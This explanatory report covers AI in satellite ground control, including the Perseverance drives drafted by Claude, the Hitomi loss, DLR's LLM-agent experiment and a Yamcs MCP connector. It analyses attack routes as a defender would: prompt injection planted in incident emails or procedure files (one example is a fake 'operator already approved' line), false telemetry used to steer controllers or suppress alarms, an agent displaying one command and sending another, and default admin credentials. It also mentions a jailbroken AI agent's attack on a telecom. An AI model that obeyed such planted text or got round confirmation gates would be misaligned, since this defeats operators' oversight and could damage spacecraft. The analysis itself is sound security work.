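# Containing AI in satellite ground segments: command separation, privileged access and telemetry integrity

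## How a satellite is commanded from the ground, and where AI now sits

The ground segment of a satellite system consists of the antennas, networks, mission control software and staff on Earth that operate the spacecraft. It sends the spacecraft instructions by radio, called telecommands or simply commands, and receives telemetry, the measurements and status messages that the spacecraft transmits about itself. Human controllers and fixed scripts have traditionally done this work. Control centres now also use machine learning and language models, mostly to help people make sense of telemetry, and some designs let the models write commands or even send them.

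An operator who brings in AI has to decide how much command authority to give it, meaning both the technical ability and the permission to have a command transmitted. One way to limit that authority is command separation, in which the part of the system that proposes a command cannot send it by itself. This works only if the operator also controls privileged access, meaning the accounts, keys and network positions that let someone command the satellite, change configuration or switch off safeguards. Command separation also doesn't establish whether the telemetry is true. The route of a single command shows where each of these problems arises.

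### From the operator's screen to the spacecraft

Suppose a controller wants to switch on a battery heater. She uses the mission control system, software such as Yamcs or OpenC3 COSMOS that builds and sends commands, and displays and stores telemetry. Its database lists every command the spacecraft accepts, with its permitted values and the bits that encode it. She picks the heater command, enters the heater's number and submits the command.

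Before the command goes out, the software checks that her account may issue it and that the values are within range. A mission can add conditions based on telemetry, such as allowing the heater to go on only while the battery voltage is above some threshold. It can also mark a command as hazardous, so that the software requires a second confirmation or a second person's approval. Each mission team decides which of these checks to use, and a small team with a cheap satellite may use very few.

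A command that passes joins a queue, where a controller can still hold or delete it. On release, the software packs the command into a packet addressed to one of the programs on board, then puts the packet into a frame, the unit the radio link carries. The frame has the spacecraft's identifier, a sequence number and a checksum. The checksum catches accidental damage but not forgery, because a forger can compute it too. Missions that secure the link therefore add a message authentication code, a short value computed with a secret key, which shows that the frame came from a key holder and that nobody altered it.

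The ground network carries the frame to an antenna that the operator owns or rents, perhaps on another continent. Equipment there puts the frame onto a radio carrier, amplifies the signal and transmits it while the antenna follows the satellite across the sky.

On board, the receiver recovers the bits. A decoder discards frames that contain errors, carry the wrong identifier or arrive out of sequence. On a secured link, it also discards frames whose authentication code does not match. The onboard computer then passes the command to the heater control program, which closes the switch. Many commands instead carry a time tag and wait in an onboard schedule for hours or days, so a harmful command can take effect long after the contact that delivered it, when nobody on the ground is in touch with the spacecraft.

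The acknowledgement comes back in stages, all in telemetry. A status field shows which frame the receiver last accepted. The onboard software reports that it accepted the command, and then that it carried it out. Some minutes later the heater current and the battery temperature should have risen. The mission control system matches the reports to the entry in its command history, and the controller ticks off the step, relying entirely on telemetry that is consistent with a working heater.

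### One temperature reading on its way back

The battery temperature reading starts as the resistance of a small sensor. Electronics on board turn it into a whole number, say between 0 and 4,095, and the software writes that number at a fixed position in a time-stamped packet. The packet goes into a frame, the transmitter sends it, and the ground station recovers it and forwards it to the control centre. There the mission control system reads the number from that position and converts it to degrees with a calibration curve from its database. Anyone who can edit that database can change the temperature shown on the screen without touching the radio signal.

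Next the software compares the value with limits. Policella, Martinez and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Innovating Space Operations with AI*, a paper on AISHGO, a project to bring AI into the European Space Agency's operations centre (ESOC) and its German counterpart (GSOC). A parameter has a soft limit and a hard limit, which is typically wider, and the mission control system alerts operators when a value crosses either. Some missions also use conditional limits, which apply only while another parameter has a certain raw value, because a unit that is switched off behaves differently from one that is running.

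Conditional limits prevent many false alarms, but they can also make an alarm on one parameter depend on the accuracy of another. Someone who falsified a unit's reported mode could change which limit applies to its temperature, suppressing an alarm even though the screen still shows the true temperature. This is an inference from how the limits work; Policella and colleagues were not writing about attacks.

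The reading is stored in an archive, where engineers and, increasingly, AI can use it. ESA's *Artificial Intelligence & Operations Innovation Team* describes MUST, a set of archive tools at ESOC that give access to telemetry, telecommand history and events together. One of them, DrMUST, searches old telemetry for patterns like the present one to find out whether the same anomaly has happened before.

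### Why the two paths form a loop

Controllers use telemetry both to choose commands and to judge their results. Commands and telemetry therefore form a loop, and a fault on the telemetry path can change which commands controllers send.

In the heater example, the battery is at a healthy 20 °C, but the screen shows −10 °C. The controller follows her procedure and switches the heater on. Her account is valid, the value is in range and the authentication code is correct, so the spacecraft accepts the frame as designed. The battery begins to overheat, even though nobody has forged a command. If the false readings continue to show a cold battery, she may well switch on the backup heater too.

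Stronger authentication on the command link does not help here, because it establishes who sent a command but not why. Checks on the reasons for a command, such as the voltage condition above, use the same telemetry as the controller. Protection has to come from authenticated telemetry, comparison with other measurements that an attacker would have to falsify consistently, or limits that the spacecraft enforces on board. A real battery often has a thermostat or an onboard cut-off, so a single false temperature would be a crude attack on a well-designed satellite. False telemetry can also make a failing unit look healthy, so that nobody sends the command that would save it.

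An AI system that reads telemetry is part of this loop even when it cannot send commands. If it reports that the battery is cold and the controller trusts the report, the controller sends a command in response.

### Commands that are hard to take back

A heater command is easy to reverse if someone notices in time. Four other kinds of command deserve more suspicion.

| Command | What a wrong or hostile one can do | What recovery depends on |
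|---|---|---|
| Fire the thrusters | Change the orbit, set the satellite spinning, use up propellant that nobody can replace | Enough propellant, power and radio contact for a correction |
| Upload software | Replace the code that runs the spacecraft, including the code that checks later commands | A protected backup copy on board, and a receiver that still accepts commands |
| Change a cryptographic key | Lock the operator out, or let somebody else in | A reserve key or an emergency mode prepared before launch |
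| Switch off the transmitter | End telemetry, so that the operator can neither see the spacecraft's state nor confirm commands | Commands sent blind, or an onboard timer that turns the transmitter on again |

All four commands on this list have legitimate uses. Operators fire thrusters to avoid collisions, patch software to fix faults, change keys as good practice and turn transmitters off to save power, so a mission cannot simply delete these commands from its database. It has to decide when each one is acceptable, which is harder to write as a rule than a range of permitted values.

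The most dramatic worries are about thrusters. In *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse* (Pultarova, 2026), Kristjan Keskküla, who heads the space cyber range at the Estonian cybersecurity centre CR14, warned that attackers could make hijacked satellites collide with others. He thought an AI-led attack of that kind could be possible in as little as two years. CR14 rehearses attacks on spacecraft with digital twins, detailed software models on which people can try commands without risk. The collision scenario is therefore based on expert judgement and exercises, and no one has carried out such an attack.

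Intermittent contact makes these problems worse. A satellite in low orbit is in view of any one station for perhaps ten minutes per pass, and a mission with few stations may wait hours for its next chance. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine notes that a security team's usual remedies (taking the machine offline, patching it, sending an engineer) all depend on regaining access to it, and that hardware in orbit often stays as it was at launch for a decade or more. The article concludes that operators should validate every file, update and command before it reaches anything mission-critical, since detection afterwards may come too late.

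*Guardians of the Galaxy* (Abbasi, Falco and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar with 40 participants from agencies, industry and universities, summarises a talk by Knut Eckstein of ESA on how spacecraft differ from other mobile network nodes. Spacecraft cannot do without their radio link, whereas a drone or an aircraft gets a cable during maintenance, and they must stay safe and available for years with no "return to base". Eckstein noted that some other nodes have weaker processors or longer communication outages. Any security mechanism on a spacecraft therefore has to meet strict safety requirements as well, because one that locks out an attacker can also lock out the operator, who cannot physically reach the spacecraft to regain control.

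### Four levels of AI authority

AI can take part in the loop at four levels of authority: reading telemetry, advising people, drafting commands and sending commands. The level depends on what the system is connected to and what happens to its output, not on how capable the model is.

AI's most modest role is reading telemetry. The AISHGO project's example is SMAI, a monitoring suite built into the telemetry tools that controllers at ESOC and GSOC already used. An operator defines a "signature", a combination of events, commands and telemetry values that should or should not occur together, and SMAI checks for it whenever new data comes down. With machine learning, the operator can also supply an example curve and have the software find similar ones, and the software can suggest which other parameters might be connected with a match. SMAI delivers the results as notifications, dashboards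 and reports.

One of the signatures that Policella and colleagues describe is an onboard event with no corresponding telecommand around the same time. It catches a unit that reconfigured itself without an order from the flight control team. The same check could in principle reveal a command that someone else transmitted, since that command would not be in the operator's own command history. It would not catch an intruder who used the operator's mission control system, because the history would include the intruder's commands.

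At the advising level, the AI explains a problem or recommends a step, and a person decides what to do. AISHGO's other tool includes an assistant called Engi, which uses a large language model to answer ground station engineers' questions about incidents. Engi searches incident logs, anomaly reports, station journals, emails and chats, and passes what it finds to the model. A second model then checks that the answer agrees with the retrieved documents. In May 2025 the developers were still working to reduce Engi's false answers, and engineers at both centres were testing it.

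Engi is a simple LLM agent, meaning a large language model that can choose when to use tools such as database queries or command interfaces. Engi's tools are searches. Any such agent is open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. An email added to an incident's record could contain such text. The second model might not notice, because it checks answers against the retrieved documents, which would include the planted email. Policella and colleagues report no such attack, and the risk is an inference from Engi's design. The damage would be limited to bad advice, since the paper describes no route from Engi to a spacecraft.

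ESA lists three of these tools in service at ESOC on an undated page about its roadmap for AI in mission operations. A forecasting tool called 4caster, which predicts the short-term behaviour of telemetry parameters, was in operation on one mission. An LLM-based assistant that helps teams find the root cause of anomalies was in operation on two. OCAI, which searches and correlates data across separate systems, was in use on six missions and could not yet answer questions in ordinary language. The page gives 2025 as a future date for completing the roadmap, so it was probably a year or more old by late 2026, and the numbers may have grown. They show that tools at the two lower levels were in operational use on a handful of missions.

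At the drafting level, the AI writes a command or sequence of commands, and a person or a command gate decides whether to send it. People made that decision for the drives that AI planned for NASA's Perseverance rover in December 2025. A command gate is software outside the AI that decides by fixed rules, and sometimes human approval, whether a proposed command may be sent. There is no sharp line between drafting and advising, because recommending a procedure is close to drafting the commands in it.

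Sending is the level at which the AI's output reaches the antenna with no separate decision in between. The simplest test is whether a command would still go out if every human in the building did nothing. An agent with command rights on the mission control system is at this level even if its written instructions require it to ask first, because the model may not follow them. A design can move to a higher level without anyone intending it, for example when a developer gives an advisory agent a general-purpose account because that was the quickest way to let it read telemetry.

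The capabilities ESA foresees on its roadmap page include automated monitoring and control of both spacecraft and ground segment. "Control" could mean many things here, and ESA does not say that a language model would issue commands. Still, ESA has already used AI for reading and advising, and it plainly has some interest in going further.

### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker can reach the loop from outside by radio, from inside the operator's ground network, or from inside a provider the operator depends on.

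An outsider with a transmitter and an antenna but no account can try to send commands to the satellite, which link authentication is meant to stop. The outsider can also transmit false telemetry towards a ground station. This doesn't require a command key, because the operator, or the operator's AI, may respond to the false telemetry by sending a harmful command.

An intruder inside the ground network can get past authentication much more easily. If he can submit a command under a valid account, the mission control system will frame it, add the correct authentication code and send it. Depending on which machines he controls, he may also be able to reach the calibration curves, the alarm limits and the documents that an AI assistant reads.

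A provider may run the antenna, the cloud servers, the network management or the AI model. Its staff, or an attacker who has broken into its systems, can hold privileged access that the satellite operator cannot easily inspect. Abbasi and colleagues summarise another ESA talk, by Markus Rückert, on how shared ground infrastructure saves money but widens the attack surface. Kratos' *2026 Space Threat Assessment* (2026) lists identities, cloud environments, software dependencies and suppliers among attackers' current targets, and reports that researchers in January found dozens of aerospace and defence organisations with exposed cloud credentials. Kratos has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells ground systems, but its observation is consistent with what others report.

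These positions all concern a satellite in operation. ENISA's *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also covers development, deployment and decommissioning. Hardware tampered with in a factory would undermine much of what happens after launch.

Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector that year from Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. The underlying ETH Zurich study, as quoted by IT Brew, found that all of them targeted ground systems or organisations' office networks, and none targeted a satellite in orbit. The total includes ransomware and floods of junk traffic, so not all 407 were attempts to command a spacecraft. In one case, a ransomware attack on the South African Weather Service cut the link between its IT systems and its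 satellite weather stations.

A French survey supports this. It rated 170 space companies on what they expose to the internet, and they averaged 705 out of 1,000, against 725 for companies in all sectors. In Journal du Net's *Cybersécurité : les inquiétantes vulnérabilités du secteur spatial français* (2026), Antoine Hautin of the Pôle d'excellence cyber, one of the bodies behind the survey, said that the remote takeover of a satellite is unlikely today but should not be neglected. He thought the flaws the survey found could let attackers compromise the ground part of command chains.

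Clémence Poirier, the ETH Zurich researcher behind the count of 407, told Pultarova in March 2026 that no AI-enabled cyberattack on a space system was known. But OpenAI and Microsoft revealed in 2024 that Fancy Bear, a Russian state-backed group, had used language models to look up satellite communications and radar technology. Andrzej Olchawa, an engineer at the space software company VisionSpace, added that understanding a spacecraft's telemetry and command formats once meant studying thousands of technical pages, and that a language model can now write the necessary software for someone with little expertise.

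Poirier's statement still seems to hold in November 2026, but it covers only what is publicly known, and the public record is thin. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports at least 25 operations against the space sector between 28 February and 30 April and describes that figure as a likely undercount. Operators often log incidents as anomalies or keep them secret, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It is even harder for victims to tell whether an attacker used AI. The nearest published case is from telecommunications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an intrusion by an AI agent, which researchers discovered because the attacker had left a working directory open to the internet.

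## AI drafts the commands and people send them: the Perseverance drives of December 2025

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars on 8 December 2025 and another 246 metres two days later, along routes that an AI model had planned. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, had used Claude, a language model from Anthropic that can also interpret images, to plan the drives. They checked Claude's commands and sent them to Mars themselves, so the trial belongs at the drafting level of authority. Perseverance gets its commands much as a satellite does, from a control team through mission software and large antennas.

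### From orbital images to a drive on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, too far for anyone to steer a rover live. Human planners have therefore drawn the routes for the past 28 years, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. They then send the plan and see only later how the drive went. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

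For the December drives, the engineers gave Claude high-resolution images from HiRISE, a camera on a NASA spacecraft orbiting Mars, along with slope data from digital elevation models and material from their years of driving the rover. Claude worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets the model write programs and handle files. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, built a continuous path from ten-metre segments, then criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints.

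Claude plotted the route and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language that dates from the earlier Mars Exploration Rover mission.

JPL's rover drivers reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Its one example is a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly than orbital images did, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. The review was useful because the drivers had ground-level images that Claude had not seen, which seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners.

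The team also ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover, checking over 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the mission uses this simulation every day and that it projects the rover's positions and predicts hazards along the way. Neither organisation says whether the team simulated the route again after the drivers edited it. A careful team would do so, because a person can introduce an error while correcting another.

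The engineers then sent the plan through NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that serve its distant missions. On Mars, the rover's AutoNav software steered around obstacles between the waypoints. AutoNav has only the view from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead, but its information is newer than the images used for the plan. The drive on 10 December took two and a half hours.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve their route-planning time, according to Anthropic, which sells the model. JPL's own announcement does not include the estimate. Neither organisation has published how long the review took, which would matter a good deal to anyone hoping to use the same arrangement for a fleet.

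### What Claude could and could not have done

Both organisations document that Claude produced a plan and that a team free to change or discard it chose to transmit it. They do not describe accounts or networks, so the rest of the separation is an inference. Claude apparently had no credential for the system that releases commands and no network route from its workspace to the Deep Space Network. It worked on files, and people passed on the results. If so, even a version of Claude that ignored every instruction could not have sent the commands itself, though it could have spoiled a file.

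The separation between drafting and sending commands also depends on which account runs Claude Code. It can run programs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so if an engineer started it from an account that can submit commands, it could send them as well as draft them.

Even with the separation intact, Claude could affect the rover through the plan it wrote. If it had mistaken soft sand for firm ground, its own second look might not have helped, since the same model would be reading the same image. The drivers could have caught the mistake if the rover's cameras had a good view of the place. AutoNav might have steered around a rock, but soft sand that looks firm is harder to avoid.

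Tampering with the inputs would have given an attacker more options. An altered elevation model could make a steep slope look gentle, and if the digital twin took its terrain from the same file, the simulation would not reveal the error. An attacker could also plant text in the background material to steer the model towards a particular route or make it add a command unrelated to driving. A reviewer who looked only at the route on a map might miss the extra command. Reading the command file itself, or comparing it against a short list of permitted drive commands, would be a better defence. These attacks are inferences from the workflow, and nobody has reported any of them.

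JPL wanted to know whether Claude could plan a usable drive, and on two occasions it could. Because this was a planning trial and not a security test, the results don't show how well the reviewers would do against doctored images or a model trying to deceive them. They also don't show how carefully people would read the two-hundredth plan after 199 good ones.

### Hitomi, and what happens when the right people send the wrong numbers

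In March 2016, the Japanese space agency JAXA lost Hitomi, a $273 million X-ray observatory, after its own operators sent it faulty thruster settings. There was no intruder, and no AI had drafted the commands. The loss shows that commands can be wrong even when they go through a proper chain of approval.

JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the settings back to 25 February, eight days after launch. Hitomi was about to extend a long bench with instruments at its tip, which would change its mass distribution. JAXA and its operations support company agreed to update the thruster settings for the thrusters' actual performance as well as for this change. The pre-launch plans did not include this work, and the two sides did not share the details of how the company would do it.

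An operator at the company used two development tools, one after the other. The first produced a table of 24 numbers, covering four thrusters and six directions of turn. Six of the numbers were negative, and the second tool needed them as positive values. The operator had used the tools before but had never done this task, and no manual explained the conversion, so the operator entered the six numbers with their minus signs.

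Hitomi's software used those numbers to work out how long each thruster should fire to produce a given turning force. To save fuel, it then subtracted the smallest of the four firing times from all of them. JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified figures, for a request of 100 units in the negative direction around one axis:

| Thruster | Firing time with correct signs | Firing time with the minus signs left in | After the fuel-saving step |
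|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

A firing time of −100 is physically impossible, and a simple range check would have rejected it. The fuel-saving step instead converted it into the normal pattern for a push in the opposite direction. The satellite would therefore push itself in the positive direction whenever it was supposed to turn in the negative one.

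The company had a simulator that could have tested the new thruster settings. One operator orally asked another to run it but didn't make clear that the changed settings needed verifying, and nobody verified them. JAXA did not notice the omission and ordered the upload without a final check of its own. An operator sent the settings on 28 February.

The operator had authority to send the command, and the responsible agency had ordered it. Message authentication would not have caught the error, because the values were wrong before anyone sent them. The process lacked a simulation of the new values and a rule that held the upload until somebody had confirmed the result. JAXA found that neither it nor the company had defined such a step. It now requires any settings that were not verified before launch to be tested on a simulator or something comparable before upload.

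To reveal the wrong settings, the simulation would have had to cover the emergency mode, the only one in which Hitomi fired its thrusters for attitude control. The satellite normally turned with reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside it, so a simulated day of ordinary observing might have looked fine. When JAXA's investigators later simulated the emergency mode with the wrong settings, the simulated satellite spun faster and faster.

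The error had no effect for the first 27 days in orbit. On 26 March the attitude software wrongly calculated that Hitomi was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour, and it set the satellite spinning by using the wheels to counter that rotation. A star tracker had measured the true attitude, but the software was set to reject readings more than one degree away from its own estimate, and it did not use the sun sensor. About six hours later the wheels approached their limit and, according to JAXA's reconstruction, Hitomi switched to its thrusters. The spin then broke off the solar panels. Satellites, too, can act on wrong information about their own condition, and JAXA concluded that future ones should check it against independent measurements such as sun sensor readings or the power coming from the panels.

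JPL ran the kind of check that JAXA's team skipped. This difference matters more than whether a person or a model drafted the commands, and it suggests that operators should put human-written commands through the same simulation as AI-written ones.

### Whether people can keep reviewing

Perseverance is one rover with an experienced team, and its drivers could spend time on a route of a few hundred metres. Operators of large constellations may not have that time. In an August opinion article, *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that constellations are becoming too large for human operators to manage easily. He expects AI to be able to help soon, and asks whether the space industry will let it.

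ESA, on an undated page about planned technology work, expects more than 40,000 satellite launches in ten years and believes traditional ways of operating them will not be viable. By November 2026 the number of working satellites was approaching 20,000, according to CNA's *Elon Musk has approval to launch 1 million satellites*. The title refers to the US Federal Communications Commission's approval of a fleet of orbiting data centres that SpaceX calls Starmind. Approval does not guarantee that the satellites will be launched, and CNA's commentator calculates that maintaining such a fleet would take roughly 500 new satellites every day.

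As a modest hypothetical, if each of 20,000 satellites needed one command sequence a day and a person spent three minutes checking each one, the checking would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 eight-hour shifts. A million satellites would require 6,250 shifts a day. Hiring that many reviewers would be expensive but possible, though three minutes allows only a brief check.

Operators can reduce the number of approvals because satellites in a constellation are often nearly identical. After simulation, a person can approve one sequence for a thousand spacecraft, although a mistake in it would then reach all thousand. Emergency commands are harder to approve in batches. Today Headline's *Overcoming conservatism in the autonomous space revolution*, an opinion article in favour of autonomy, argues that keeping teams of engineers ready around the clock does not scale to constellations. Contacts are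 also short, so by the time a person approves a manoeuvre, it could be too late to help.

Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of a space voyage and keep human travellers safe. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, concludes that AI should do the heavy computation while human experts on the ground still make the final decisions, because models perform poorly when events have no precedent. In TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, NASA's acting chief AI officer, Kevin Murphy, also calls human judgment and validation essential.

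These arguments are strongest for crewed flights and one-off missions. They are weaker for routine adjustments to a communications satellite, which have plenty of precedent. Halliwell's point also has a gap, because the fact that people cannot look at everything does not mean an AI should have authority over what they no longer look at. Fixed software already does much of this work. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, for example, make collision-avoidance manoeuvres without a controller approving each one.

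A possible compromise is to let only reversible commands skip human review. An AI could then adjust a heater or repeat a data transfer, while a thruster firing, a software upload or a key change would wait for a person. Reviewers would have much less routine checking to do and could concentrate on the commands where a mistake would do the most harm.

Deciding which commands count as reversible is difficult. In July 2022, operators of NASA's small lunar spacecraft CAPSTONE tried to read diagnostic data from its radio, but the command was badly formatted and made the radio inoperable. A rule that sorted commands by purpose would have let this one skip review, because requesting data seems safe. Commands that skip review therefore still need automatic checks on their exact form.

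JAXA could have corrected Hitomi's thruster settings on any of 27 days, but nobody knew they were wrong. A command belongs in the reversible group only if the operator would notice a bad result, could still reach the spacecraft, and could undo the damage before it became permanent. Settings that take effect only in an emergency fail the first condition, since routine telemetry does not show that they are wrong. Avoidance manoeuvres are also difficult because they use up propellant, yet there may be no time to ask for approval, so operators have to agree limits on them in advance.

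### A spacecraft that takes no commands

AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, has announced Autonomy-1, a spacecraft that is to complete its whole mission in Earth orbit "without a single command from the ground" after it separates from its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The team will receive telemetry but send nothing up, so the question of who may send commands would not arise. AstroForge intends to run the software first in shadow mode on another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, where it will make decisions without controlling anything, so that engineers can compare those decisions with what actually happened.

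If Autonomy-1 has no working command receiver, attackers can't command it with a stolen operator account or a hostile transmitter. False telemetry is also much less dangerous, because controllers who believe it have no way to act on it. If the team instead leaves a working receiver unused, an attacker could still try it. The software and sensors remain exposed either way, and without a receiver, the ground team couldn't correct code that someone had altered before launch.

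In exchange, the team gives up its means of rescuing the spacecraft. A command link does not guarantee a rescue, as AstroForge learned in 2025 when it lost Odin, a $3.5 million spacecraft. Gizmodo's *Asteroid mining startup loses its spacecraft somewhere beyond the moon* recounts that the company tried to command Odin for more than 18 hours a day without any sign that the commands were arriving. Onboard recovery can work even when commands from the ground do not get through. NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue* (2023) reports that CAPSTONE stopped receiving commands on 26 January 2023, and that eleven days later an automatic onboard timer designed for this situation rebooted the spacecraft and cleared the fault.

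That timer, however, handed control back to people, who could then deal with whatever else was wrong. Autonomy-1's software would have to finish the repair alone, even for faults its designers never thought of. A wrong sign in a table of thruster settings would stay wrong for the life of the mission. A software failure could also affect other operators, because the spacecraft will be in Earth orbit and nobody will be able to order it out of another satellite's way.

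## AI agents connected to mission control software: the DLR experiment and a Yamcs connector

Perseverance's engineers passed Claude's drive plans to the command system themselves. An operator can remove that step by connecting a language model directly to the mission control software, so the model reads live telemetry and submits commands. Whether a person still decides which commands are sent then depends on whether the accounts, tools and queues are set up correctly.

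In *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, Campanelli and Hiebl (2025) describe an LLM-agent system that they built at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), connected to the open-source mission control system Yamcs, and ran against a simulated satellite. The model has a tool that sends commands, and the design includes a step in which an operator confirms each one. A developer has also published a free connector that lets AI assistants use Yamcs. It also provides a tool for sending commands, but its documentation describes no confirmation step.

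### A simulated satellite and three agents

The DLR team ran its experiment on NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites, rather than on a spacecraft. NOS3 runs flight software of the kind that operates real spacecraft and connects it to simulated hardware, orbit and sunlight. Yamcs was the ground software, so commands took much the same route through the control system as they would on a mission.

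The language model, for example Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3, ran on a local server. This kept mission data away from outside companies and avoided dependence on a cloud service. Three programs, which Campanelli and Hiebl call agents, divided the work:

- The telemetry agent regularly fetches important parameters from Yamcs and compares them with fixed rules in a configuration file. When a reading breaks a rule, it logs an alert. As described, this work needs no language model.
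- The reporting agent periodically gives the model the latest telemetry, alerts and actions, and displays the short summary that the model writes.
- The procedure agent diagnoses faults, plans responses and sends commands. The model writes down what it intends to do, calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step.

The procedure agent has four tools. It can search a knowledge base, read the latest telemetry, ask the operator to confirm a command, and send a command to Yamcs.

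The knowledge base consists of text files with command definitions, operating procedures and descriptions of the spacecraft. A script splits the files into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. When the agent searches, the software finds the passages with embeddings closest to that of the question and adds them to the model's input. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, suits a new mission because procedures exist before launch, while flight data doesn't. However, anyone who can edit the files can influence which commands the agent proposes.

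Operators use a dashboard with telemetry plots, alerts, an action log and a chat box. The agents and the dashboard exchange information through a shared store, which also holds confirmation requests.

### From a weak solar panel to a switched-off load

The test scenario begins with a healthy satellite. An operator uses the simulator's terminal to halve one solar panel's efficiency. The satellite then uses more power than it generates, and its battery starts to drain.

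The telemetry agent's rule sets a minimum battery voltage of 24.0 volts. When the reading is 23.5 volts, an alert appears on the dashboard, and the operator asks the procedure agent to diagnose the problem. The agent finds that the battery voltage is falling and the solar array is producing only 18 volts in full sunlight. It searches the knowledge base and finds advice to check the individual panels and, if they generate too little power, to switch off non-essential equipment. It reports probable damage to a solar panel and recommends switching that equipment off.

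The operator asks for a procedure. The agent searches again, finds the command that sets the satellite's power switches, and fills in switch 3 and state 0 (off). It then calls the confirmation tool, which displays the command, its values and a reason on the dashboard. After the operator clicks "Confirm", the agent calls the sending tool and Yamcs accepts the request. Telemetry then shows switch 3 as off, and the battery voltage falls more slowly or levels out.

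Campanelli and Hiebl conclude that local, openly available models can handle the reasoning this scenario requires. Their account supports only the narrower claim that the parts work together on one fault for which the knowledge base contains a procedure. They do not report the number of runs or a success rate. For future work, they list measuring task success, diagnostic accuracy, response time and the effectiveness of human oversight, and testing more complex, cascading failures.

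Parts of the scenario also look more like a worked example than a log. The paper gives the solar array voltage as "e.g., 18V", and in one of its written thoughts the agent attributes the problem to the "recently simulated panel degradation". The model could not have learned from telemetry that the fault was simulated, so either it had other information or somebody edited the text. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that the model could diagnose a fault it had not been told about.

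### What enforces the confirmation

Campanelli and Hiebl write that the confirmation step leaves the human operator with "ultimate authority over all commanding actions". They describe an agent that requests confirmation, pauses, and uses the sending tool only after the operator clicks. But the same agent has both the confirmation tool and the sending tool, and they attribute the mandatory confirmation to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task.

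Campanelli and Hiebl do not say whether code also enforces the rule. The sending tool could, for example, refuse a command unless the dashboard had recorded a click for it. They describe no such check, but they write that confirmation points must be "strictly enforced", so the software may contain one.

If only the prompt enforces confirmation, the agent has the sending level of authority. It might skip confirmation by mistake or because of a prompt injection, such as a line added to a procedure file claiming that the operator has already approved emergency load shedding. As far as the paper shows, the sending tool would then work normally. Nobody has reported such an attack on the DLR system. The risk is inferred from the system's design, and in the experiment it could have affected only a simulated satellite.

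If the sending tool checks only that the operator recently clicked to confirm, the agent could display one command and send another. The dashboard should therefore store the exact command and values that the operator saw, and the tool should send only that stored copy, once. It would be simpler to let the dashboard send the command and give the agent no sending tool.

An example in the paper shows why operators need to read the values in a command. In one sample request, the agent proposes to set switch 0 to state 1 and gives load shedding as its reason. In the solar panel scenario, state 0 means off. If the states mean the same thing in both examples, the command would switch equipment on when the aim was to switch it off, and an operator who read only the reason would have clicked "Confirm". The mismatch is probably a slip in the paper and not something the agent did.

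Campanelli and Hiebl are considering separate agents for planning, diagnosis and execution, mainly to handle more complicated situations. This would create command separation only if the planning agent could not use the execution agent's login and something other than a language model decided what the execution agent may send. They also want to add hardware manuals and possibly old anomaly reports to the knowledge base. This could improve diagnoses, but the agent would then read text written by many more people.

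### A connector with 34 tools

The Yamcs connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI assistants to find and call tools in other software. With it, people can add Yamcs to an assistant without building a system like DLR's. A NASA team has also experimented with MCP for its Science Cloud. NASA's *What Is the Model Context Protocol?* warns that an untrusted connector carries all the risks of installing unknown software.

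The connector's original repository is yamcs-mcp-server on GitHub, written by the user PaulMRamirez. Glama's *Yamcs MCP Server*, an entry in a directory of such connectors, reproduces the instructions and lists 34 tools. An AI assistant can use the tools to look up parameters, read the command history, run commands, shelve alarms and disable data links.

PaulMRamirez's *Yamcs MCP Server* lists default settings that switch on every group of tools, including commands, and log in with the username "admin" and the password "password". The defaults point to a Yamcs server on the user's own computer and to a simulated mission. These settings are convenient for trying out the connector, and the instructions recommend Yamcs's example simulation for that purpose. The documentation mentions no use with a satellite in orbit.

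The connector's default settings become dangerous if someone moves it to a real mission and changes only the server address. All the tools stay switched on, and the administrator login works if the mission has kept that account and password. The sample configuration for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant for personal computers, sets only the address and the mission, leaving the other settings at their defaults.

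Turning off the command group may not be enough either. The instructions also list a tool in the processor group that can issue commands, and that group has its own setting. The tool may no longer exist, because the tools listed in the instructions plus a separate health check total 35, one more than Glama's count. A user would need to check the installed version.

The command tool has a dry-run option that makes Yamcs check and build a command without sending it. The assistant decides whether to use this option, so it helps a user test a command but does not restrain a manipulated agent. Some AI clients ask the user for approval before each tool call, but the user may be able to turn this setting off.

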